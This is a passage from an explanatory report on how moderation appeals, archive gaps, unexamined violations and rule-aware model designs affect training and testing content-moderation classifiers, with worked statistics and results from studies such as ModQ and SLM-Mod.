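Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, which reviews a small number of the company's moderation decisions. For many cases, the Board publishes a long decision that sets out the facts, the rule, the arguments on both sides and its reasoning. Meta has to follow the Board's ruling on the post but can reject its wider recommendations.

In January 2021, for example, the Board overturned the removal of a Brazilian Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer. The company had already restored the post and called the removal a mistake. Recording only the reversal would add one compliant example of a picture showing nipples to the corpus. The Board also explained that the company's nudity policy made an exception for raising awareness of breast cancer, and that Instagram's shorter public guidelines left this exception out. A model can apply the exception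 to other posts, and the people who maintain the guidelines can fix the omission.

The Oversight Board's recommendations can affect far more than one case. Meta had answered 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could. That is a loose commitment, and some of the recommendations have little to do with interpreting rules. One on Meta's progress list is that Facebook publish how many profiles, pages and accounts it restricts.

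Reasons can also show that "keep" and "remove" were not the only choices. Appeals Centre Europe describes a case in which Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the picture but showing it only to adults, as the policy provides. A log would probably record this as an ordinary reversal, so a model trained on it would not learn that the policy required an age limit.

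The reasons for an appeal decision may rely on standards outside the written rules. Appeals Centre Europe and the Oversight Board both consider human rights as well as the platform's policies. If either body decided a case on human rights grounds, the builder should give the model those standards too or leave the case out. Otherwise the model would have to reach an answer that its rules don't support.

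| Procedure | Is the rule public? | Is the content public? | Are the arguments public? | Is the outcome public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit modmail | Only if a moderator also cited it publicly | Only if moderators restore it | No | Only if the comment reappears |
| Lemmy | Often, in the log | Often, for comments | Only if someone posts them | Yes, in the log |
| Platform's internal complaint | In general terms, in the EU database | No | No | As totals |
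| Out-of-court body | In published cases | Described in published cases | Sometimes summarised | As totals, and in published cases |
| Oversight Board | Yes | Described in detail | Yes, for both sides | Yes |

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the law to "a self-graded error rate". The reversal rate can differ greatly from the actual error rate, even when reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

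Suppose moderators remove 1,000 comments and 100 of the removals are wrong. People have more reason to appeal when they have done nothing wrong, so suppose 20% of those whose comments were wrongly removed appeal, compared with 5% of the others. That makes 20 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer reverses 20 of the 65, or 31%, although only 10% of all the removals were wrong. The other 80 errors remain because nobody appealed them.

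In general, if *e* is the error rate, *r* is the reversal rate under perfect review, and *w* and *c* are the shares of people who appeal after wrong and correct removals, then

r / (1 − r) = [e / (1 − e)] × (w / c)

In the example this gives 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, so *r* is 4/13, or 31%. The reversal rate equals the error rate only if people appeal equally often whether or not the removal was wrong. If people whose comments were wrongly removed are less likely to appeal, perhaps because they are new and don't know how, the reversal rate will be lower than the error rate.

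TikTok's figures show how large the gap can be. According to the trade publication Global Dating Insights, later checks confirmed that 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions were correct, yet the company reversed 46.2% of complaints in the EU. Probably many complaints concern other kinds of decision, or the staff who review complaints are more lenient than those who check the automated system. If both figures described the same decisions and every review was perfect, people would have to be about 35 times as likely to complain after a wrong decision as after a correct one, which is hard to believe.

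Reviewers' mistakes make the labels less accurate but don't necessarily change the reversal rate. If the reviewer in the example rejects 5 of the 20 justified appeals and grants 5 of the 45 unjustified ones out of sympathy, the reversal rate is still 31%, but a quarter of the changed labels are wrong.

Reversals can still establish a minimum number of errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff, explains how. If reviewers reverse *R* removals, and at most a share *ε* of those reversals are not genuine corrections, then at least (1 − ε)*R* removals were wrong. A reversal is not a genuine correction if it results from goodwill, new evidence or a change of policy. In the example with the sympathetic reviewer, *ε* is 0.25 and the minimum is 15 wrong removals, far below the real total of 100. The minimum is still correct when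 appeals are selective, but it is less informative.

Agarwal and colleagues use this minimum to check whether a platform kept its promises. If a platform promised that at most 3% of its removals would be wrong and then reversed 4.7% of them, it broke the promise unless more than 36% of the reversals weren't genuine. The reversals must all belong to the removals under study, so a researcher can't divide this month's reversals by this month's removals. A low count isn't evidence that the platform kept its promise, because a platform can lower the count by rejecting more appeals. The count also misses errors that occur when reviewers misread a rule in the same way as the original moderators.

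### Violations that stay up

Appeals mostly correct mistaken removals. If the houseplant moderators overlook an advert, its author has no reason to complain, and other members may just scroll past it. *Report Appeals*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, records about 7,650 appeals in the first half of 2025 against actions on users' own content or accounts, of which Tumblr approved 3,255. Tumblr received only 161 appeals about how it had handled someone's report, and approved none. It classed 159 of these as invalid, usually because they were really new reports or new appeals. Tumblr began offering this second type of appeal only when the Digital Services Act required it, as Automattic's *EU Number of Appeals* explains.

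People who want to challenge a decision to leave content up often face obstacles. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found incomplete feedback, missing reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure.

Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 2,100 disputes about content that platforms had left up, but roughly half came from three civil society organisations that focus on hate speech. Its 63% overturn rate therefore depends heavily on which disputes those organisations chose to send. Few subreddits have anyone who would submit such disputes under their own rules.

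Correcting a corpus only through appeals therefore makes its labels more lenient. Suppose the houseplant moderators made 100 wrong removals and also missed 100 violations. Appeals might fix 20 of the wrong removals and none of the missed violations. The labels would be more accurate overall, but the training data would now contain 100 violations labelled as compliant and only 80 compliant comments labelled as violations. To correct the missed violations, the builder needs a sample of comments that stayed up, including some that nobody reported.

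### Adding appeals to a corpus

A builder with access to appeals should keep the original decision and separately record the result of the appeal, including whether the reviewer rejected the alleged violation, pardoned the user, accepted new evidence or decided by default. The label should change only if the reviewer found that the comment hadn't broken the rule. If the reviewer restored the fern comment because its author agreed to delete the link from her profile, the original label may have been correct.

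Appeals decided on the merits also make good test cases, because either an earlier decision was wrong or someone thought it worth contesting. The test should include rejected appeals as well as successful ones, because a model that approved everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only restored comments. As with disputes between moderators, the builder should score these cases separately from the main test.

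When a reviewer gives reasons, the builder can add them to the rules. A model given the reversal of the fern decision without the reasons might learn that links on profiles are allowed, or that moderators are lenient with people who have sick ferns. A note under Rule 4 saying that self-promotion means seeking customers would rule out both lessons. The builder should test the note on other cases, because the prompt now contains the answer to the fern case.

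The rule's wording at the time also matters. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions, and since May 2026 Open Terms Archive has tracked 36 sets of terms from six services for User Rights twice a day. Researchers can therefore match newer decisions to the exact terms in force, which they often can't do for subreddits.

Weighting the appeals can correct for differences in who appeals. In the example of 1,000 removals with perfect review, commenters appealed one in five of the wrong removals, so each of the 20 successful appeals should count five times. They appealed one in 20 of the correct removals, so each of the 45 rejected appeals should count 20 times. The weighted totals are 100 wrong removals and 900 correct ones, which gives the true error rate of 10%.

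In practice nobody knows those appeal rates in advance, but the builder can estimate them by having independent moderators judge a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. If these moderators checked 200 of the 935 unappealed removals, they would find about 17 errors, which implies about 80 errors among all 935. Adding the 20 successful appeals would give an estimated error rate of about 10%, with a margin of about three percentage points. The sample would also include removals affecting people who never appeal, such as newcomers who assume the moderators must be right.

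## What public records leave out

A builder can correct a label only if the comment and the decision are both on record. Suppose people post ten adverts in the houseplant subreddit in one day. AutoModerator removes three of them within a second. A moderator removes two more within the hour and another the following evening, without giving a reason. One author deletes her own advert, and nobody reports the last three. A researcher who downloads the threads a month later finds only the three that nobody reported, and they look acceptable to the community.

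Survivorship bias removes some violations from the data, and selective labels leave others in it marked as compliant. Saving comments earlier would recover some of the lost adverts, but the three that nobody examined would still be marked as compliant.

### Text that disappears

*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) measured how much text disappears from Twitter. The Internet Archive had saved a 1% sample of tweets as people posted them. Elmas took 3.48 million of these from 2020 and requested them from Twitter in October 2021. 61% were still available. For tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory, the figure was 15%. Across all the datasets for which Twitter gave reasons, account suspensions caused 54% of the losses and users' own deletions caused 34%.

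Most of the missing tweets about conspiracy theories supported them, while most of the surviving ones were critical. Tweets that depicted immigrants as a threat survived 46% of the time, compared with about 65% for those that depicted them as heroes or victims. But removal can also leave the remaining text harsher. The share of QAnon tweets containing hate speech rose by 5.4 percentage points after the losses, perhaps because Twitter had suspended cheerful promoters of the theory and left its angry critics.

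Training data drawn from surviving public records contains few examples of the content that moderators remove most thoroughly. A builder can check for this bias by comparing the data with a sample saved in real time, as Elmas recommends. Reddit's "[removed]" markers also help because they show how many comments each thread has lost, though not what those comments contained.

An archive has the text of a removed comment only if it copied the comment before the removal. Pushshift usually saved new posts within a day. If *T* is the time between posting and removal, and *d* is the archive's delay, the archive has the text of a fraction P(*T* > *d*) of removed comments. An archive that copied each houseplant comment an hour after it was posted would have only one of the six removed adverts, the one that stayed up until the next evening.

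The delay before an archive copies a comment excludes nearly all automatic removals and the quickest human ones. A model trained on the rest learns mostly from violations that took people time to notice or decide on, and may do badly on plain spam. Some researchers exclude fast removals on purpose. *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (2023), a study of comments on the video-streaming site Twitch, left out those moderated within a second because bots had probably caught them. An archive's cut-off comes much later, and nobody chooses it. A model builder can measure its effect by recording new comments for a week and checking which of the removed ones the archive also has.

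Archives also have gaps that moderation didn't cause. In *Caveat Emptor, Computational Social Science*, Gaffney and Matias (2018) examined a Reddit corpus that its publisher had advertised as containing every public comment. Reddit numbers comments and posts in sequence, so a skipped number suggests a missing item. A reply to a comment that isn't in the corpus is clearer evidence. Up to February 2016, the corpus lacked as many as 943,755 comments and 1.5 million posts, or 0.043% and 0.65% of the total. By June 2017, the possible losses had grown to about 36 million comments and 28 million posts.

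Deletions don't explain these gaps, because Reddit returns a marker for deleted content and the corpus includes the markers. The gaps have no consistent direction, but they cluster in particular months and communities. In 78 subreddits, at least 20% of comments were missing. Gaffney and Matias consider the risk from missing data minimal for machine learning and high for research on user histories. A moderation model can involve both kinds of work. If it needs the whole thread or the author's past comments to apply a rule, a small gap may remove the evidence that decided the case.

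### Missing reasons, deleted posts and absent people

Archives preserve some removals without linking them to a rule. Kachwala and colleagues acknowledge that PluRule underrepresents communities that moderate silently, because it relies on moderators' public explanations. They add that it probably leans towards less severe violations, since moderators often remove serious offences without comment. A model trained or tested on such data sees many examples of mild rudeness and off-topic remarks, but few threats. To measure the difference, a builder can draw a random sample of unexplained removals from a log or a live recording, ask moderators which rules apply, and compare the mix of rules broken with that of the explained removals.

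Users also delete many of their own posts. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, a blog post by the researcher Joseph Reagle, reports that users had deleted 20% of posts in a group of technology subreddits and 32% in subreddits on sensitive subjects such as depression. In three popular advice subreddits, the share ranged from 43% to 59%, depending on the subreddit and the year.

In r/AmItheAsshole, one of those advice subreddits, the share of posts marked as removed rose from 14% in the 2018 sample to 78% in the 2022 sample. Moderators may not have caused all of the rise, because Reddit appears to have begun marking posts as removed about 90 days after posting if their authors had deleted their accounts. Authors had also deleted 43% of the 2022 posts, so at least a fifth were both removed and deleted. A researcher who sorts posts into "removed by a moderator" and "deleted by the author" will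 therefore misclassify some.

Authors may regret and delete posts that break the rules, such as insults, or acceptable ones, such as descriptions of an illness, so deletion can bias a model in either direction. If personal stories disappear most often, a model trained on the remaining posts may treat such stories as out of place in an advice forum. The builder can learn which subjects authors delete by recording posts when they appear and checking later which are gone. The builder should keep deleted posts separate from compliant ones, since an author may have deleted a post because a moderator complained.

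People who leave a community don't produce any text to recover. In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) collected users' activity for three months before and after 25 interventions on Reddit, including bans of whole communities, removals of posts, and quarantines, which make a community harder to find. Activity fell after nearly all of them. When Reddit quarantined r/GenZedong in March 2022, comments there by the users in the dataset fell from 226,832 to 39,053.

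The dataset has no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall the interventions caused. It includes only people who had posted at least ten messages in the community before the intervention. Some of them would have stopped posting anyway, and newcomers don't count towards the later total. After a ban, there is no activity inside the community to measure.

If a rule drives away the people who used to break it, later data will contain few violations of it. A model trained on that data may then perform worst on the most effective rules. Posts from the months just before a community adopts or starts enforcing a rule are a better source of examples, provided people label them under the new rule. Tracking the same users before and after that date also shows whether they changed what they wrote or stopped posting.

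### How many violations stay up

Most datasets treat comments that nobody examined as compliant. *CPL-NoViD* (2023), for example, trained a model using NormVio's 32,000 unmoderated conversations as examples of compliance. Ye and colleagues found signs in their own data that this assumption is sometimes wrong. Among 1,000 comments that moderators had left up, software that detects offensive language and a classifier trained on removals both flagged the same 43 as apparent violations. Most of the 43 were highly offensive, and one read "well you are a moron so i guess it could be worse".

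*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimated how common such comments are. (This is a different Park from the one who built NormVio.) The study used the eight norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had found across Reddit, broadening some of them. For example, the norm about views on Donald Trump became a norm against inflammatory political claims about the left or the right.

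Labelling enough random comments by hand would have been expensive because most break no norm. The researchers therefore began as Chandrasekharan and colleagues had, by training one classifier per subreddit, but for a set of 97 popular subreddits. They ran all 97 classifiers on a random sample of comments that were still online, 485,000 from May 2016 to March 2017 and 188,000 from the last three weeks of December 2020. They counted a comment as flagged if at least 80 classifiers would have removed it.

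Paid annotators who had passed a test then checked some of the flagged comments, 32 per subreddit for the first period and eight for the second. Three annotators judged each comment, and the majority vote decided. About one flagged comment in five broke a norm. One of the researchers read 400 unflagged comments from each period and found violations in 1% of those from the first and 1.25% of those from the second.

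These figures combine into an estimate for each subreddit. In one run of the calculation, the classifiers flagged 25% of the comments in r/videos. If 20% of those and 1% of the rest were violations, the overall rate was

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 5.75%

The researchers estimated the margin of error by repeating the calculation 1,000 times on randomly resampled data. The second term also shows that the classifiers missed more violations than the paper's reported recall of 0.99 suggests. In this example, 0.75 of the 5.75 points, or 13% of the violations, come from comments the classifiers didn't flag. The calculation adds those violations back, so the misses don't distort the estimate.

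In 2016–17, 6.25% of comments broke at least one norm, compared with 4.28% in December 2020 (95% confidence interval: 2.50% to 6.26%). The paper's abstract describes these as shares of all comments, while its results section describes them as shares of comments left online, a difference of about half a percentage point for 2020. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of the violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second. The 10.54% figure is rough because it depends on annotations of just 188 removed comments.

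Moderators enforced some norms much more than others. In 2016–17 they removed 35% of pornographic links and 26% of comments that abused or criticised moderators, but only about 4% each of misogynistic or vulgar slurs and inflammatory political claims. Links are easy for AutoModerator to recognise, which may explain part of the difference. Personal attacks made up 62% of the violations still online in 2020.

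Some of these comments may have been acceptable where they appeared, since a few communities allow vulgar or sexual remarks. But leaving out political and adult subreddits lowered the 2016–17 rate only to 5.26%. The annotators also saw each comment without its thread and looked only for breaches of the eight shared norms. They would have missed an advert in the houseplant subreddit, so the share of comments that break some rule is probably higher in many communities.

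A later estimate shows that the share of violations moderators catch also depends on the community. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, measured personal attacks in replies from six subreddits in December 2022.

| Subreddit | Personal attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Share of attacks removed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
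| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 84% |

The last column gives upper limits because Wei and colleagues lacked the text of many removed comments and counted every removal as a personal attack. The true figure for r/legaladvice could be far below 84%, since its moderators remove many comments for being off topic. In r/politics, however, moderators missed at least 90% of personal attacks.

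### A perfect detector with 10% precision

If 4,280 of 100,000 comments are violations, and moderators remove one violation in ten and nothing else, there will be 428 removals. A perfect detector would flag all 4,280 violations, but a researcher who scored it against the removals would count only 428 of those flags as correct and measure its precision as 10%. A model that flagged exactly the comments the moderators removed would score 100%, although it would miss nine violations in ten.

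Training on the same labels causes a similar problem. If every violation has the same 10% chance of removal, a model that fits the labels perfectly will predict a 10% chance of removal for even a blatant violation. With the usual 50% cut-off, it will approve everything.

Balanced datasets hide most of this. Of the roughly 99,570 comments left up, 3,850 (3.9%) are violations. If a test contains 1,000 removed comments and 1,000 kept ones drawn at random, about 39 of the kept ones will be violations, and the perfect detector's precision will appear to be 96%. The test contains far fewer wrong labels for each removal, although the labels themselves are no better. Choosing kept comments from the same heated threads as the removals, as many benchmarks do, probably brings some of the errors back.

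### When violations and detection can be separated

For a comment with features *x*, such as its words and its subreddit, let *v*(*x*) be the probability that it breaks a rule. Let *c*(*x*) be the probability that moderators catch and remove it if it does. If moderators never remove compliant comments, then

P(removed | *x*) = *v*(*x*) × *c*(*x*)

A model trained on removals learns this product. Suppose 40% of sarcastic replies break the houseplant subreddit's civility rule, and moderators catch 5% of those. Suppose also that 4% of comments with links break Rule 4, and moderators catch half. They remove 2% of the comments in each group, so the removals alone give no hint that sarcastic replies are ten times as likely to break a rule. (If moderators also remove compliant comments by mistake, with probability *m*(*x*), the formula gains a third unknown in the term [1 − *v*(*x*)] × *m*(*x*).)

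The builder can separate *c* from *v* if *c* is the same for every comment. The model then ranks comments correctly, and only the scale of its predictions is wrong. To fix the scale, the builder needs some comments that are certain to be violations. The share of those that moderators removed is *c*, and dividing the model's predictions by *c* gives *v*.

It also helps if something changes *c* without changing *v*. Suppose one moderator of the houseplant community reads every comment on Sundays. If people post the same kinds of comments on Sundays as on other days, Sunday's removal rate for each kind equals its violation rate. If the Sunday moderator reads only some of the comments, comparing days shows how much more that moderator catches, but not how many violations are missed even on Sundays.

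Usually neither condition holds, because the features that make a comment a likely violation also make people notice it. An obscene insult is more likely than a polite one to break a civility rule, and more likely to attract a report. A larger log won't solve this, so the builder needs either an assumption about *c* or labels for comments that moderators didn't choose.

### Repairing the data

Recording comments as people post them can save text that would later be lost. In the opening example, it would save the three adverts that the moderator removed and the one that its author deleted. It may miss the three that AutoModerator caught, because the program has to record a comment before the filter acts. For those, the builder needs the moderators' cooperation. The three unreported adverts would still have the wrong label.

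A random audit is the most dependable remedy for unexamined violations. The builder draws visible comments at random and asks people who know the rules to judge them, with the context that moderators would have. To estimate a violation rate *p* to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, the audit needs about

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (0.2² × *p*)

comments. For a rate of 4.28%, that is about 2,150. For a rule that one comment in 1,000 breaks, it is about 96,000, which is more than most communities could manage.

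Wei and colleagues reduce the work by sorting comments into groups with a classifier, auditing a random sample from each group, and weighting the results by group size. Suppose a classifier puts 90,000 comments in a low-risk group and 10,000 in a high-risk group, and auditors find violation rates of 1% and 34%. The estimated overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 34% = 4.3%. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still judge a random sample from every group. In the six subreddits, this method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than simple random sampling.

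An audit can also supply training examples, but a few thousand labels won't cover every rule. Reweighting can correct for which comments moderators examine, just as it can for who appeals. If moderators look at half of the comments with links and 2% of those without, each examined comment with a link counts twice and each examined comment without one counts 50 times.

Weighting the examined comments works only if the data includes whatever led moderators to look at them. Moderators often look because a user reported the comment, and only moderators can see those reports. Every kind of comment must also have had some chance of being examined, because weighting can't make up for a kind that nobody ever examines.

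Reweighting also requires comments that moderators examined and kept, and logs that record approvals contain some. The public logs that Guo and Caine collected list 3,374 approved comments and 5,685 removed ones. An approval is better evidence that a comment follows the rules than a lack of moderator action. However, moderators mostly approve comments that a filter or another user has flagged, so a model also needs ordinary comments, preferably from an audit.

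Another approach, called learning from positive and unlabelled cases, treats removed comments as known violations and the rest as a mixture of violations and acceptable comments. In its simplest form, it assumes that *c*, the chance that a violation is removed, is the same for every violation, and divides a comment's predicted chance of removal by *c*. If *c* is 10%, a comment with a 6% chance of removal has a 60% chance of being a violation.

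The removal rates that Park, Seering and Bernstein found for different norms show how badly this assumption can fail. Moderators removed 4.86% of all violations in 2016–17 but 34.53% of pornographic links. Dividing 34.53% by 4.86% gives a violation probability of 710%, which is impossible. A separate *c* for each type of rule would be more realistic, but the builder would need an audit to estimate each one. The method also assumes that every removal was correct, so the builder should first drop doubtful ones, such as comments that moderators removed along with an entire thread.

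When the data can't support any of these assumptions, the builder can report bounds. Suppose a detector flags 4,280 comments, of which moderators removed 430 and nobody has examined the rest. If the removals were correct, the detector's precision is between 10% and 100%. That range is too wide to be very useful, but having people check 200 of the 3,850 flagged comments that stayed up would narrow it quickly. If they confirmed 150 of the 200, the estimate would be about 78%. For someone who already has a model, this is probably the check that takes the least work to find out whether its apparent false alarms are real.

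### Pretraining on surviving text

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. If that text includes public Reddit threads copied long after people wrote them, the model sees mostly what survived. It can still learn a lot about rules, because rules pages survive, as do many moderators' explanations and members' arguments about what a rule means. The model also learns what people in each community usually discuss and how they talk.

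A model trained on the surviving text can't learn much about what the rules forbid from what is absent. How often something appears in that text equals how often people write it multiplied by the share that survives. Houseplant threads with no fertiliser adverts look the same whether moderators removed the adverts, the rules discouraged people from posting them, or nobody in the community sells fertiliser.

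Text that survives moderation still contains rule violations. In the example of 100,000 comments, moderation lowers the share of violations only from 4.3% to 3.9%. A model pretrained on the remaining comments is exposed to nearly as many personal attacks as people wrote, usually with no sign that they broke a rule. Votes are a weak signal of violations. Park, Seering and Bernstein found that violating comments from 2020 had an average score of about 6, compared with 12 for comments in general, but received just as many replies.

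Removing comments changes the public record more in strictly moderated communities and on certain subjects. In Ye and colleagues' data, moderators removed no comments in some subreddits and 22% in another. Kim and colleagues suspect that many communities remove much of the criticism of their moderators. Where this happens, the surviving threads make members seem more satisfied than they are, and a model trained on those threads could absorb that impression without seeing a rule against criticism or a removed complaint.

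## Training a model on rules and decisions

A model pretrained on surviving threads may already have learned each community's habits. Training it on moderators' decisions can reinforce those habits or teach it to use the rules it receives, depending largely on where the rule enters the training. Developers have left the rule out, used it as a label, put it in a question, and offered it as one of several possible answers. A useful check on each design is whether the model's answer about the fern comment could change if the houseplant moderators rewrote Rule 4.

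Most of the systems below date from before 2025 and use language models that are now far behind the best. Their scores are out of date, but developers still choose among the same designs.

### Classifiers that do not read the rule

*Crossmod* (2019) describes a tool that relies entirely on earlier decisions. Each of its classifiers learns from one community's removed and kept comments, then votes on whether to remove a new comment. The tool combines these votes. Its designers interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits and tested the tool on simulated live conversations from two subreddits with more than 10 million subscribers. Voting helps a new community with few decisions of its own. But if the houseplant moderators banned thank-yous, the votes would stay the same, because no classifier receives the rule.

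Park and colleagues trained nine classifiers on NormVio, one for each broad type of rule, using the type of rule that the moderator cited as the label. Each classifier takes a comment, with or without the conversation and the subreddit's name, and predicts whether the comment breaks a rule of that type. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.79.

The subreddit's name helped most with harassment. It corrected 154 cases that the comment-only model had wrongly flagged as harassment, and in 106 of them moderators had cited a civility rule. Park and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the name which communities have no harassment rule and treat such insults as incivility. The name therefore substituted for the list of rules, so if one of those communities added a harassment rule, the classifier would still label these insults as incivility.

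Xin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation*, tried to bring the rules in as an input. They pooled the rules of ten fashion subreddits and ten gaming subreddits, and software reduced them to six topics for fashion and eight for gaming. For each topic, a classifier combines the numbers that represent the post, *c*, with those that represent the topic, *r*:

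probability of removal = σ(*w·c* + *u·r* + *b*)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and training sets *w*, *u* and *b*. The classifiers then vote, with more weight given to those whose topics resemble the post. Xin and colleagues report better results than four systems that ignored the rules. But in each classifier *u·r* is the same for every post, so rewriting the rule can make that classifier stricter or more lenient overall, but can't make it stricter about spoilers and more lenient about adverts. The rule's content otherwise affects the result only through the weighting of the votes.

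### A separate question for each rule

*CPL-NoViD* put the text of one rule into a prompt with a blank for the answer. The prompt also contains the subreddit's name, up to six comments from the conversation and a question about whether the last comment breaks the rule. The language model T5 fills the blank, and training raises the probability of "Yes" for violations and "No" for compliant comments. T5 had already learned to fill blanks in ordinary text, so the method adds no new parts to the model.

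The method scored 0.782 on NormVio, compared with 0.765 for Park and colleagues' design. Replacing BERT with the newer T5 raised the score of Park and colleagues' design to 0.778, so most of the gain came from the language model. Always giving the more common answer scored 0.626. The method scored lower than that when trained on few examples, with 0.54 for 10 examples of each rule type and 0.60 for 50.

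*CPL-NoViD* also tested each type of rule after leaving it out of the training data. The score fell only from 0.79 to 0.78 for hate speech, but from 0.82 to 0.74 for spam and from 0.72 to 0.62 for content rules, such as bans on spoilers and low-quality posts.

These falls could be small even if the model cannot read an unfamiliar rule, because in NormVio a removed comment and its matching compliant comments come with the same rule. The model could therefore ignore the rule and predict only whether moderators would remove the comment for any reason. The ModQ team found possible evidence of this shortcut when they tested the same model on every rule in each community. On Reddit it scored only 0.53 at separating comments that broke no rule from the rest. However, they had left out the conversation, and the model scored 0.80 on Lemmy, so the shortcut may be only part of the explanation.

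### Choosing from the whole list

*Asking For It* presents two versions of ModQ, the model that chooses from a community's whole list of rules. Both use a form of BERT pretrained on conversations.

ModQ-Extract uses a method that developers designed for finding the answer to a question in a passage. The comment and the community's name are the question, and the numbered list of rules is the passage. For each word of the list, the model estimates the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. If the moderator cited "No self-promotion", training reduces the penalty

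−log *p*(answer starts at "No") − log *p*(answer ends at "self-promotion")

When used, the model picks the most likely start and end. If the words between them span two rules, the software chooses the rule they cover more fully.

ModQ-Select scores the rules one at a time and chooses the one with the highest score. With five rules, the fern comment produces five training pairs, labeled 1 for Rule 4 and 0 for the other four. Training therefore pairs every removed comment with rules that the moderator did not cite, which the yes-or-no training on NormVio did not do.

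The list itself offers shortcuts. If most communities put civility first, a model can do well by choosing the first rule whenever a comment looks rude. The ModQ team blocked several of these shortcuts by changing the lists while they trained ModQ-Extract:

- They shuffled the rules, so that position was no help.
- They renumbered them at random, so that "Rule 1" had no fixed meaning.
- They dropped one rule at random, so that the model could not memorise a community's list.

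If the rule dropped from the list is the one the moderator cited, the same comment has a different correct answer, and the model can get both versions right only by reading the list. A random drop removes the cited rule only one time in six from a list of six rules, the average on Lemmy, and one time in three from a list of three, the average in the shortened Reddit lists.

The ModQ team set aside 20 communities and 20 rules, then randomly split the remaining cases into 80% for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the model and 10% for testing. Training ModQ-Select takes only about five hours on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

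The table gives macro-F1 scores. The figures for rule types are simple averages over the ten types found in both datasets, calculated from the separate scores in *Asking For It*. "No violation" is the score for separating comments that broke no rule from the rest.

| Model | Lemmy, rule types | Lemmy, no violation | Reddit, rule types | Reddit, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word counts only) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
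| CPL-NoViD, without the conversation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| NormVio's classifiers | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ModQ-Extract | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| ModQ-Select | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

ModQ-Select has the best overall results, but its lead on Lemmy is small. Naive Bayes, which counts the words in a comment using a separate model for each community and has no access to the rules, comes within seven points of it on Lemmy's rule types. A model can therefore get most of that score by learning which words appear in the comments each community's moderators remove. Naive Bayes failed on Reddit, probably because the data contain only about 22 comments per community, compared with 98 on Lemmy. Sharing one model across communities helps when each has so few cases.

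A model also gets credit for choosing the wrong rule of the right type, so the scores don't measure exact-rule accuracy. ModQ-Select's most common mistake was to find no violation where moderators had found one, especially under rules on civility, content, format and how the community is run. It also tended to confuse format rules with content rules, which overlap in many communities.

Every model did worse on the 20 communities and 20 rules that the team had set aside. *Asking For It* shows the drops in charts without giving figures. Both versions of ModQ still did better than the older systems in nearly every category, and their lead was clearer on the unseen rules. This supports giving a model the whole list of rules. But 20 rules is a small sample, and an unseen rule in this test is a new combination of rule and community, so "Be civil" from one subreddit could be in the test while almost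 the same words from another were in the training data.

### A separate model for each community

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model for each of 15 popular subreddits. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on examples of a particular task. Each model received a comment, the comment before it and the subreddit's rules, and output "True" if the comment was undesirable or "False" if it wasn't. It was trained on 8,000 comments from its subreddit, half of which had been removed, taken from the 2016–17 collection that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had also used.

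They trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's existing weights *W* unchanged and learns a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Zhan and colleagues chose a rank of 16, so *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. The correction therefore needs only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. This makes it practical to keep a separate correction for each community.

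The best small model matched moderators' decisions on 77.9% of a balanced test, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, which was given the rules but not trained for the task. The small models' agreement with moderators ranged from about 91% in r/changemyview to 60% in r/AskReddit. They caught more violations than the general models but also raised more false alarms, some of which may have been correct. For example, the r/changemyview models flagged jokes about the community's award, the delta. Zhan and colleagues found that moderators had removed nearly identical comments.

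The small model also did better than GPT-4o on tests in which 1%, 5% or 10% of comments had been removed. Its AUC, the chance that a removed comment gets a higher score than a kept one, was about 0.79, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o. AUC doesn't depend on how common removals are, so this result doesn't show what share of the flags moderators see would be right.

Nothing in fine-tuning required the models to use the rules in their prompts. Each model saw one subreddit's rules, in the same words, in all 8,000 examples, so the rules could not help it tell one example from another. A test on other communities fits this explanation. Zhan and colleagues gave each model comments from a new subreddit but kept the rules of its original one in the prompt. The model for r/aww, a subreddit for pictures of cute animals, agreed with the moderators of r/movies on 80% of comments, as often as the best general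 model did with the correct rules. Models also did not reliably transfer better between subreddits with similar rules. The link between rule similarity and transfer was statistically significant in two of 45 tests, about what chance would produce.

Fine-tuning a separate model for each community works well for imitating a busy team of moderators, but it is a poor way to teach a model to follow rules. *MoMoE* (2025) later combined several expert moderation models into one system for use across communities, which helps communities with little data of their own.

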